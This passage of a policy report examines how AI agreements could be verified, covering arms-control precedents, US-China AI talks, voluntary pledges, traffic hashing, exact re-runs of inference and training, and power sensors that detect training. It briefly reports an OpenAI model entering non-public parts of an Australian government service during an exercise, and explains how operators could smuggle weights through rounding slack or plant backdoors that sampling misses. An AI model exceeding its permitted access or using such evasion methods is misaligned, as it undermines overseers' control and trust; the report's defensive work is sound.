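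Together, the two objections make a serious argument against the draft. Its inspections would have been weak at detecting violations and would have exposed a lot of sensitive information. Inspectors visiting a vaccine plant would learn a good deal about the vaccine, but the plant could use the same tanks to grow anthrax a month later. A better protocol may have been possible, but the convention has gone without verification ever since.

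### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential, because agreements with inspectors have done better than the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none. Their cases only partly support this, since limits succeed most often on weapons that are easy to recognise, and the missile treaties may owe their success as much to that as to inspectors. It therefore matters whether AI is closer to missiles or to biological weapons in how easily it can be recognised.

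| What inspectors look for | Civilian uses | Can someone copy it? | How inspectors recognise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Very few | No | Size and shape |
| Uranium and plutonium | Power and research | No | Weight and radiation |
| Weapons chemicals | Many, for the ingredients | No, but chemists can make more | Analysis of a sample |
| Dangerous microbes | Medicine and research | Yes, by growing them | Analysis of a sample |
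| AI chips | Nearly everything they do | No | Appearance, serial number, power use |
| Model weights | As many as the model has | Yes, perfectly | Examining or running the file |

The comparison with arms control is most promising for chips. According to Scher, only a handful of companies make the most advanced ones, including TSMC, Intel, SMIC and Samsung. Inspectors could count new chips as they leave the factory, much as they counted missiles at Votkinsk. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and the largest data centres are at least as conspicuous as a missile base.

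The starting count would still be a problem, as it was with the SS-23s. Those 72 missiles equalled about 4 per cent of the number the Soviet Union destroyed under the treaty. A country that hid the same share of a million H100-class chips would keep about 40,000. At typical training efficiency, those chips would need a year or more to repeat the Grok 4 training run described earlier. That might be tolerable under a rule about the very largest models, but not under a stricter one.

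Recognising forbidden work is harder. An SS-20 differed from an SS-25 by 20 centimetres in one stage, and the Soviet Union could not lengthen that stage without building a different missile. Permitted and forbidden computations can run on the same chips, so a data centre is more like a chemical plant, where inspectors have to test what the equipment is making. Managed access is a useful precedent because it can restrict a chemical test to a yes-or-no answer, and researchers want much the same from a device that checks a computation without revealing the model.

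Inspecting chips would also meet more political resistance than inspecting SS-20 missiles did. The missiles had no civilian use, but hospitals and banks run on chips in commercial data centres, and companies with secrets there would probably lobby against letting inspectors in.

The comparison with missiles does not hold for AI models, because their weights can be copied. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could watch a missile burn and know it was gone, but an operator can delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and keep another copy on a hidden drive. Microbes are the closest match, which is discouraging because governments gave up on verification in biology. AI research also resembles biology in that some of it can be done in facilities too small for inspectors to find reliably. Scher cites an analysis finding that about half of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama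 3 and DeepSeek-V3, needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. No inspectorate could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and finding out which ones takes many more chips.

AI methods also improve much faster than missiles did. Wasil and colleagues observe that New START and the Biological Weapons Convention both struggled to keep up with new technology, such as hypersonic weapons and synthetic biology. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a computing limit that stayed fixed for the 15 years of New START would end up permitting systems that would have needed about 33,000 times the limit at the start.

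The INF Treaty's standing commission for practical problems met 26 times in 13 years and agreed on 16 amendments to the inspection procedures. It never had to change what counted as a banned missile. A commission for AI would have to keep changing the limit itself, and each change would reopen negotiations between the two governments.

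## What have governments agreed on AI so far?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Neither promise limits what either country may build, so an inspector would have almost nothing to check. Other governments and many AI companies have signed broader pledges. Some of these are more demanding, but they still depend largely on the signatories' own reports.

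### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

Washington and Beijing had held official talks on AI once before. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start them in San Francisco in November 2023, and officials met in Geneva the following May, according to Fudan University. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States treated them as a specialised channel for managing AI risk. No further official talks took place for more than two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*,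 finds remarkable given how fast the technology is moving.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping revived the idea of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. China announced the plan in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), but CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that Washington did not immediately issue a matching statement.

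Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a more definite proposal to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that he wanted each country to notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. Bessent described this as a communication channel, not a treaty. His colleagues kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, although that was the subject China most wanted to discuss. China's official account, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI and does not mention the proposal.

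Trump and Xi accepted a channel later that week in Washington, and their governments published separate texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The Chinese version describes the same dialogue and channel but uses the term "artificial intelligence" (Xinhua, 2026, *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*).

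The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new term, "super intelligence". Trump's officials apply it to AI in general, so the difference may be harmless. But a government that wanted to keep quiet about an accident could argue that the model involved was not a super intelligence.

A bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. Bessent's proposal had a rough threshold, the national security event, but it does not appear in what the two governments published. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained what a notification would contain.

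The leaders also differed on what the talks were for. On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, then warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

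### What came of the November talks?

Chinese officials expected to do the detailed work in November. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quoted a person involved in the negotiations as saying that time had been too short in September. The account suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a major risk and what kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that fails to report.

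Bessent's agenda overlapped only in part with China's. In a speech on 10 November he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary had listed neither topic, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out. By 17 November neither government had announced a date for the dialogue. When a reporter asked in October when it would meet and whether senior officials would attend, China's foreign ministry told him to ask the department in charge, Wallstreetcn reported.

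Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not gone into what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

Bessent went further on his return, saying that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. On AI, the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains only Xi's general call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control. It does not mention military decisions, the dialogue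 or the channel.

The military understanding therefore rests on one side's description. Even if Xi did accept it, a rival could hardly check that it was being followed. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets in a few seconds counts as "involved", and an observer who sees only the strike cannot tell how much the officer decided.

Neither government appears to have announced a separate round of the dialogue by early December. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, so the leaders' conversation there may have been the only talks. The circumstances were discouraging. Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI chips. When a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about an American agreement with nine other countries on AI supply chains, the ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles, according to China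 News Service. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Who would answer a warning?

The two governments have not said publicly who staffs the channel, what triggers an alert or what the recipient should do with one. Earlier agreements were more precise. When the United States and Russia set up a link for cybersecurity incidents in 2013, they named the State Department in Washington and the Ministry of Defence in Moscow to run it around the clock. According to the announcement, archived by the American Presidency Project, the link was meant for quick inquiries that would reduce the risk of misunderstanding and escalation.

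Barack Obama and Xi went into similar detail on hacking in 2015. emptywheel's *Obama and Xi Set Up a Red Cyberphone* (2015) quotes their plan for a hotline and two meetings a year, at which officials would review how promptly and how well each side had answered the other's requests for help. Each government could check the other in a modest way, by comparing the requests it had sent with the replies it had received.

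A recent accident shows the kind of incident the AI channel would have to handle. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, according to EconoTimes. If the service had been Chinese, American officials would have had to decide whether this was a reportable incident, with no agreed definition of one. If Chinese officials had noticed the intrusion first, they would have had to guess whether the model had entered by accident or American spies had sent it. Christopher LaRoche warned of this kind of misreading in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

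A prompt message could calm such a situation, but only if the recipient believed it. The recipient might doubt it because a spy agency that had been caught would also call its operation an accident. Records that the sender could not have altered would make the message more convincing, so even a hotline would benefit from technical verification methods.

An AI developer will usually know about an accident before its government does. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, gives large AI developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, and 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. A federal official who relied on reports like these might be unable to tell Beijing about an accident for two weeks.

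A year without an alert is even harder to interpret, because the recipient cannot tell whether there were no incidents or the other side hid them. Victims or journalists may expose an incident later, much as an East German news report exposed the Soviet SS-23 missiles, but an accident inside a company's network might never become public.

### The Paris Call and the pledges before it

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to have outsiders test AI models "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the words "where appropriate" allow a company to decline a test.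 The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

An older pledge, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* (2024), was stricter in some respects. Governments announced it at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit in February 2025, and four more companies joined later. Each framework had to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

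The Seoul pledge required companies to publish a document by a deadline, so anyone could check that part of it. The research organisation METR found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then had published a policy. The others faced no penalty. Outsiders have much more difficulty finding out whether a company follows its policy, and since each company sets its own threshold, it can choose a lax one that is easier to meet.

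The Seoul summit followed one at Bletchley Park in Britain, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the *Bletchley Declaration* in November 2023. The signatories acknowledged that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to work together to understand the risks. The declaration sets no tests, deadlines or limits. Several governments set up AI safety institutes around this time, and some of these now test models together.

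Biden and Xi made a narrower statement in Lima in November 2024, affirming the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is clearer than what Bessent described two years later, because it concerns one decision that very few people can make. But it is no easier to verify, because an inspector would have to examine the systems that carry launch orders, which are among the best-kept secrets of any nuclear power.

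### The United Nations and China's new organisation

The UN General Assembly set up two bodies for AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on risks and benefits in an annual report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested parties, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can inspect a company or a country. The panel might still help a future inspectorate, because rivals who want a rule against dangerous models must first agree on which abilities are dangerous.

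On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Independent oversight would be a real step towards verification, but governments would have to create the overseer and give it access. Two months earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

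China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. Xinhua reported that the Chinese foreign ministry repeated this on 28 September and offered to keep talking to Washington. China gives up little by taking this position as long as the UN bodies have no inspectors, so it is weak evidence that Beijing would accept inspection.

China has also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and it began a year later with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI and keep a few American companies from dominating it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as a criticism of American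 chip controls.

Anyone who designs a global inspection system will have to answer Pakistan's complaint. A country without leading AI companies has little reason to welcome inspectors if the rules mainly keep it from buying chips. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty addressed a similar problem with a bargain: states without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards and became entitled to help with civilian nuclear power. Access to chips or models could be offered in the same way in return for AI safeguards, but China's organisation offers to share AI without requiring safeguards, and the US government has so far been more interested in restricting access.

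| Instrument | Parties | Duty | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU | Cooperate on understanding the risks | None |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | Publish a safety framework; hold back models above the company's own risk threshold | Anyone can see whether a framework exists; the rest depends mostly on the company's word |
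| Biden-Xi statement (November 2024) | US, China | Keep humans in control of nuclear use | None |
| UN panel and dialogue (August 2025) | UN members; experts in a personal capacity | Summarise evidence; discuss policy | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (July 2026) | 29 countries, led by China | Cooperate and share AI | None known |
| US-China dialogue and channel (September 2026) | US, China | Exchange views; communicate about incidents, which the texts leave undefined | None; a hidden incident may come out later |
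| Paris Call (November 2026) | 6 countries, 10 companies | Allow outside testing "where appropriate"; share alerts | Whatever outside tests a company accepts |

### Do talks without verification help?

Supporters of the US-China dialogue think its main benefit is familiarity, because officials who already know each other's names and vocabulary can sort out an accident faster than strangers can. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes this case in its title. Xiao likewise argues that practical cooperation can continue alongside competition. Supporters have some historical evidence, since the presidents of Argentina and Brazil toured each other's nuclear plants before their countries agreed to mutual inspections.

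But such habits have often lapsed when relations worsened, which is when they were most needed. The twice-yearly meetings on hacking that Obama and Xi planned in 2015 stopped after 2017. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

Voluntary exchanges of information do not reliably lead to inspections. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed in 1986 to send each other annual reports on their laboratories and other relevant activities. In most years since, fewer than half have done so, and the convention still has no verification.

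Under the 2015 agreement on hacking, unlike in the AI dialogue, both governments knew what the rule was and had some evidence about whether the other was keeping it. Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets by computer for commercial gain, and security companies could look for breaches on their customers' networks. One of them, FireEye, reported in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen considerably. The fall began in mid-2014, so the 2015 agreement cannot have been the only cause. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

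Washington and Beijing currently have no agreed limit on AI that their talks could replace. Trump opposes one, and Kratsios has said that dialogue must not lead to global governance. Critics worry that talks take the place of limits because leaders can claim an achievement without giving anything up, and Bessent did call the understanding on military AI one of the main successes of Trump's trip. But if the talks ended, the two governments would most likely have no contact on AI at all, which would make a misread accident more dangerous.

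The criticism applies better to the Paris Call. Its signatories already wanted to cooperate, and the governments and companies most likely to object had stayed away. The signatories could have set a date for the first outside tests or defined the incidents they would report. Some of the same companies had accepted a deadline in Seoul two years earlier.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed to the Security Council that governments start with a rule every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have instead started with the alert system. It is the easiest part to agree on and could be useful in an emergency, but it gives inspectors no experience with verification. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent mentioned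 would help more with later verification, because two governments enforcing a rule about dangerous models will need tests whose results both accept.

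## Can a data centre's work be recorded and re-run without exposing secrets?

The work of models that answer users' questions can probably be recorded and re-run without exposing secrets. An operator could record all the traffic into and out of its data centre, give inspectors only hashes of it, and re-run a small random sample in a sealed room when they ask. Experiments in 2026 reproduced many models' answers bit for bit. But nobody has built the recording device or the sealed room, and public demonstrations of checkable training have used only small models.

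### Recording the traffic

Naci Cankaya and four colleagues describe in detail how to do the recording in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, the proposal for hashing traffic mentioned earlier. They would run every cable between the data centre and the outside world through a gateway, because a secret computation is of little use to a cheat until its results leave the building. Network taps in the gateway copy the data passing along the cables.

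Suppose a customer sends a question to a model that has passed the weapons test described earlier. The operator's own equipment removes the encryption that protected the question on the internet. The gateway then overwrites the message's spare fields and evens out its timing, since either could carry a hidden signal, and computes a hash of the contents. It does the same to the answer on its way out.

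Only the hashes go to the inspecting party, along a separate optical fibre. Both sides note when each hash arrives. The operator keeps the full text of the traffic, because it may have to produce any part of it later. If the operator changes a single character, the text will no longer match the hash.

Hashes protect secrets only when there are too many possible messages to guess. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of about 200,000. An inspector who held the hash of a one-token message could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which matched. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess almost any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many messages together.

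Storing the traffic would be affordable. A year of traffic from a data centre with 100,000 chips of the H100's generation would fill an estimated 1,260 petabytes at most. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 per cent of the data centre's cost. The estimate assumes a very wasteful data format, so the real figure should be much lower.

### Watching the other side's equipment

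A state can't easily rule out a hidden flaw in a chip made by its rival, so the design never requires it to rely on its rival's chips. Each side supplies the processors it needs to trust and watches the other side's through optical splitters. In its simplest form, a splitter is two glass fibres fused together so that the light divides between them. It contains no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope.

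The inspecting party supplies the processor that computes the hashes. This processor sees the operator's traffic in readable form and could leak secrets if its output went unchecked, so a splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the processor sends. The operator has the same traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and spot anything extra.

The hashes then pass through the operator's relay, which sends them on at regular intervals. This removes any message hidden in their timing or in the light itself. Because the relay could alter a hash, a second splitter lets the inspecting party see what the relay sent.

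The cleaning step needs random numbers, and a party that chose them alone could use them to signal. Each side therefore commits to a secret number before it sees the other's. Both sides then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

### Opening a record in a sealed room

Cankaya, who works at the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the later stages in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft, and asks experts to find its mistakes. The inspecting party picks some of the stored hashes, perhaps months after the work was done. The operator then has to bring three things into a sealed room: the matching text, the model's weights and a description of how it ran the model. The room is inside the operator's own data centre, so the secrets never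 leave the site.

The room contains at least three small groups of computers. The operator trusts one, the inspecting party trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. Each group receives the same material, checks that the text matches the hashes and re-runs the computation. It then tests whether the computation complied with the rule, for example by confirming that the answer came from the model that passed the weapons test. A verdict leaves the room only if the groups agree on it. If nothing is wrong, the verdict may be only a list of the hashes they checked.

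A computer simple enough to trust is too slow to run a large model. It can send the calculation to a fast, untrusted commercial chip, as long as it doesn't also send the chip the answer the operator recorded. A corrupted chip without that answer can't copy it, so it has to do the calculation to match it.

If the operator can't produce text that matches a hash, it fails the check. If the text matches but the re-run gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the computation, or there may have been a technical fault. Cankaya leaves it to negotiators to decide how to tell these apart.

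Arms control researchers have built simpler versions of such a room. CIVET, a system for inspecting nuclear warheads, analysed radiation measurements and showed inspectors only whether the object had passed. CIVET had one narrow task, whereas a room for AI would have to run many different programs on a developer's most valuable files. Cankaya warns that even a few bits leaked from such a room could matter.

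### How many checks are enough?

The inspecting party can check only a tiny share of the records. Suppose the operator has misreported a fraction p of them. One random check misses the misreporting with probability 1 − p, and k checks all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 0.1 per cent and k is 3,200, the inspecting party has a 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 4 per cent, chance of missing every false record, so it catches the operator about 96 per cent of the time.

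| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% is false | If 0.1% is false | If 0.01% is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,200 | Nearly 100% | 96% | 27% |
| 32,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 96% |

The formula does not include the total number of records, so the data centre in the storage example, which could produce about 29 billion answers of 600 tokens each a day, takes no more work to check than a site a thousandth of its size. The same arithmetic applied to New START's inspections, but computers could re-run thousands of records a day.

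Deterrence needs even fewer checks. If an operator misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 288 checks would be enough to reach the 25 per cent threshold from the earlier worked example.

But the formula limits only the share of false records, and a small share can still be a large number. In the same data centre, 0.1 per cent is 29 million answers a day. At the largest site known in mid-2026, 0.1 per cent is the work of about 700 H100 chips. The sample would almost certainly miss a single forbidden answer.

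The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks detect only half of the false records they test, the inspecting party needs about twice as many checks. Honest records that fail to reproduce are a more serious problem, because the formula applies to them too. If one honest record in a thousand failed, 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of casting suspicion on an innocent operator.

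### Why must the re-run match exactly?

Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and does the same after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. An AI chip adds huge numbers of values in parallel, and different chips and programs add them in different orders.

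If inspectors accept re-run results that only nearly match the recorded ones, a dishonest operator could hide information in the permitted differences. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* rates this as by far the largest gap left in its design. It estimates that, in the worst case, the operator of a 200,000-chip site could smuggle out a terabyte, enough for a large model's weights, in under three days. Requiring exact matches would close this gap.

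*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) tested whether exact matching is practical for inference. Cankaya ran models from the Mistral, Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM families on rented Nvidia chips, using two common programs without modification. When he repeated a run under the same conditions, nearly every model gave results that were identical to the last bit. The exceptions were a few models with compressed weights, including Kimi-K2-Thinking, whose software added some numbers in whatever order they arrived. Switching to a different routine for the same compressed weights solved the problem in at least one case.

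To allow a later re-run, the operator has to record the chip type, the exact weights, how it divided the model among chips, the software versions, and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chips processed together. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number for each step.

The inspecting party can re-run the work without having the same chips. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia chips on ordinary processors. For individual parts of Qwen3-4B, a small model, it matched every intermediate value in nearly all tests. The exceptions were very short texts on the H100, for which Nvidia's software sometimes used a secret routine that the program couldn't imitate. Without such a program, a re-run on a different type of chip reveals much less. It still exposed an operator who had compressed the weights by another method,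 but could not detect a false batch size, which might conceal extra work.

The re-runs would be cheap. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 typical requests a day to a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would occupy about three high-end server processors. For 32,000 very long requests, he estimates 275 processors, though the number would be nearer 460 at the efficiency he assumes for the smaller job. Imitating the AI chips' rounding would multiply these numbers by at least ten. Even several thousand processors would cost little compared with a data centre containing 100,000 AI chips.

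He has not yet extended the imitation program to "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for each token and include most of today's leading models. However, several of these models reproduced exactly on identical chips, so an inspector could check them now if it had the right type of chip and a safe way to use it.

### Can inspectors re-run training as well?

In 2023, before the network-tap design, Yonadav Shavit proposed checking training in a similar way. AI chips would occasionally log a fingerprint of the weights they were holding. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would re-run parts of it to see whether they produced the logged fingerprints. Shavit's scheme relied on the chips to log accurately. Taps record at the cables instead, so an operator could add them to chips it already has.

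*SciCheck* (2026) describes a recent version of the spot check. The trainer divides the run into short segments, saves the weights at the start and end of each, and publishes a hash that covers a group of segments. A random draw then decides which segments to re-run, so the trainer can't alter the chosen ones in advance. The trainer keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which greatly reduces storage.

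Training is harder to check than inference, partly because the data entering and leaving the data centre reveals less about it. A model answering questions can run on a few hundred chips, and the traffic to and from those chips is mostly readable text. A training run may use the whole data centre for weeks while little of interest goes in or out. To see more, inspectors would have to tap the cables between the chips, which carry far more data. Cankaya expects that they could record only random samples of it.

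Each check of a training run also takes much more compute than a check of a request. If the developer of Grok 4 had recorded its training run as a million steps, re-running 3,200 of them would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 400,000 times as much as re-running 3,200 typical requests. This would take a thousand H100 chips about six weeks.

Sampling also gives weaker protection, because a few bad steps can affect the finished model. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small number of training examples is enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret signal sets off. If a developer tampered with ten steps in a million, 3,200 random checks would have only a 3 per cent chance of finding any of them. Sampling is therefore better suited to checking a limit on the size of training runs than a ban on particular data.

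Finally, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that two ordinary training runs using the same procedure on the same machines end with different weights, because small rounding differences build up over millions of updates. A hash mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the runs followed different procedures.

Some researchers accept near matches. *OVIG* (2026) does so because exact replay is hard to combine with software optimised for speed. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, tested a similar approach on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. They also made each check smaller by dividing the work into blocks that cover a few layers of the model for a few steps. But when they re-ran inference in a common low-precision number format, the rounding errors were large enough to conceal an attack.

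Donaghy and colleagues instead removed the differences by making every type of chip add numbers in the same order and round them in the same way. They then trained a model with 1.6 billion weights. Anyone can now re-run any step of its training on a home computer and get exactly the published result, but the method made training several times slower. They also published all the data and code, so they did not have to deal with secrecy.

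*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that checks a training run while keeping the training method private. It takes a quick fingerprint of the weights at every step and replays a few randomly chosen steps. In a test with a two-billion-weight model, this slowed training by at most 19 per cent. The system relies on disguised software on the trainer's machine, which the trainer is supposed to be unable to alter. This protection may be good enough for a scientific leaderboard, but a government's hackers would probably break it.

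Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* proposes the most ambitious plan, which uses zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof shows mathematically that a calculation was done correctly and reveals nothing else, so the inspector's computers would never handle the weights. Shavit had written that such methods "cannot efficiently execute computationally intensive programs" like the training of a large model. The plan is to prove only small, random pieces of the training run and use taps between machines to tie the proofs to the actual network traffic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights.

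| Work | Largest model tested | Does the re-run match exactly? | Extra training time | What the inspecting party must rely on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donaghy and colleagues | 1.6 billion weights | Yes | Several times slower | Enough volunteers to re-run the steps |
| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion | Yes | Up to 19% | Software the trainer can't alter |
| Jin and colleagues | 14 billion (fine-tuning) | No, nearly | 11–36% for language models | A protected processor at the operator's site |
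| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | 7 billion (repeatability only) | Yes | 1.6–8.2% for repeatability | Taps and proofs that do not exist yet |

The small slowdown in the last row suggests that exact repeatability need not make training several times slower. But it was measured on only eight chips, and splitting a model in the ways that the largest runs require would add to it. The plan does not yet cover runs spread over several data centres, nor does it cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), both of which leading developers depend on heavily. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype of the simpler case to take about three years.

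### What nobody has built yet

No one has built the gateway yet, although most of its parts are on sale. Frankfurt's stock exchange already uses 60 devices to tap and time-stamp its trading traffic. Cankaya and his colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, with one server to inspect and another for the re-runs. A version fit for a treaty would take longer. Cankaya notes that the best existing device for cleaning traffic is a reprogrammed commercial switch, and that rivals would probably want purpose-made circuits that are harder to tamper with.

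The sealed room is further from being ready. Baker and colleagues list small computing clusters that both sides can physically secure among the main things still to be built. Harack and colleagues say a workable scheme would need a data centre that both sides have verified, as well as special hardware in the data centres under inspection. Cankaya's three separate groups of computers would avoid the need for one machine that everybody trusts, but he has not settled some basic questions, such as how to install each side's equipment safely or supply it with power.

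The design also requires that information have no other way out of the building, so, as at Votkinsk, watching the gate is not enough. Guards would have to control what people carry in and out, and sensors would have to detect radio signals and messages sent along power lines. Cankaya thinks it more realistic to keep such leaks very small than to stop them completely.

Even a perfect gateway would not show what the chips were doing while no traffic passed through it. If re-runs show that the declared work needed nearly all of a site's computing power, little was left for anything else. If the chips were supposedly idle for half the month, inspectors would need other evidence, such as measurements of electricity use. Inspectors can also only monitor traffic at buildings they know about.

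A government could also practise its attacks in secret on a copy of the system, and use only those that worked every time. This would still be risky, because the copy might not match the real installation and one failed attempt could expose the government. Before relying on the system, each side would want its own experts to spend a long time trying to break it.

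## Can sensors and chip security features reveal prohibited computing?

In the laboratory, sensors can already detect when a single AI chip is training a model. Three experiments in 2026 identified training with an error rate of about 3 per cent or less, using only the current in a power cable or readings from the chip's own instruments. Such sensors could fill a gap left by the network traffic recordings described earlier, which cannot show what chips do while no traffic leaves the building. But none of the experiments covered more than eight chips at once, and the chip security features that a treaty would need most do not exist yet.

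### Why training leaves a trace

The current a chip draws changes with the work it does. To answer a question, the chip only has to run the model forwards, multiplying the incoming numbers by the weights to produce an answer. Training adds two stages, in which the chip works backwards through the model to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error and then adjusts the weights. The backward stage takes about twice as much calculation as the forward one, so training on a piece of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model forwards on it.

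The adjustment is the easiest stage of training to recognise. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) explains that moving numbers to and from memory probably takes up most of this stage, so the chip calculates less and its power use dips. The dip recurs with every training step, whereas inference has no adjustment stage.

Inspectors could watch for these patterns using AI chips' built-in sensors, which measure power, temperature, memory use and so on. Software can read these sensors without slowing the chip, but an operator who controls that software could report false readings or replay old ones. Inspectors could instead clamp their own probe around the power cable. A probe measures only current, but the operator can't change what it records without changing the work the chip is doing. Inspectors would need access to the chips to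 install the probe, and would probably have to monitor it on site.

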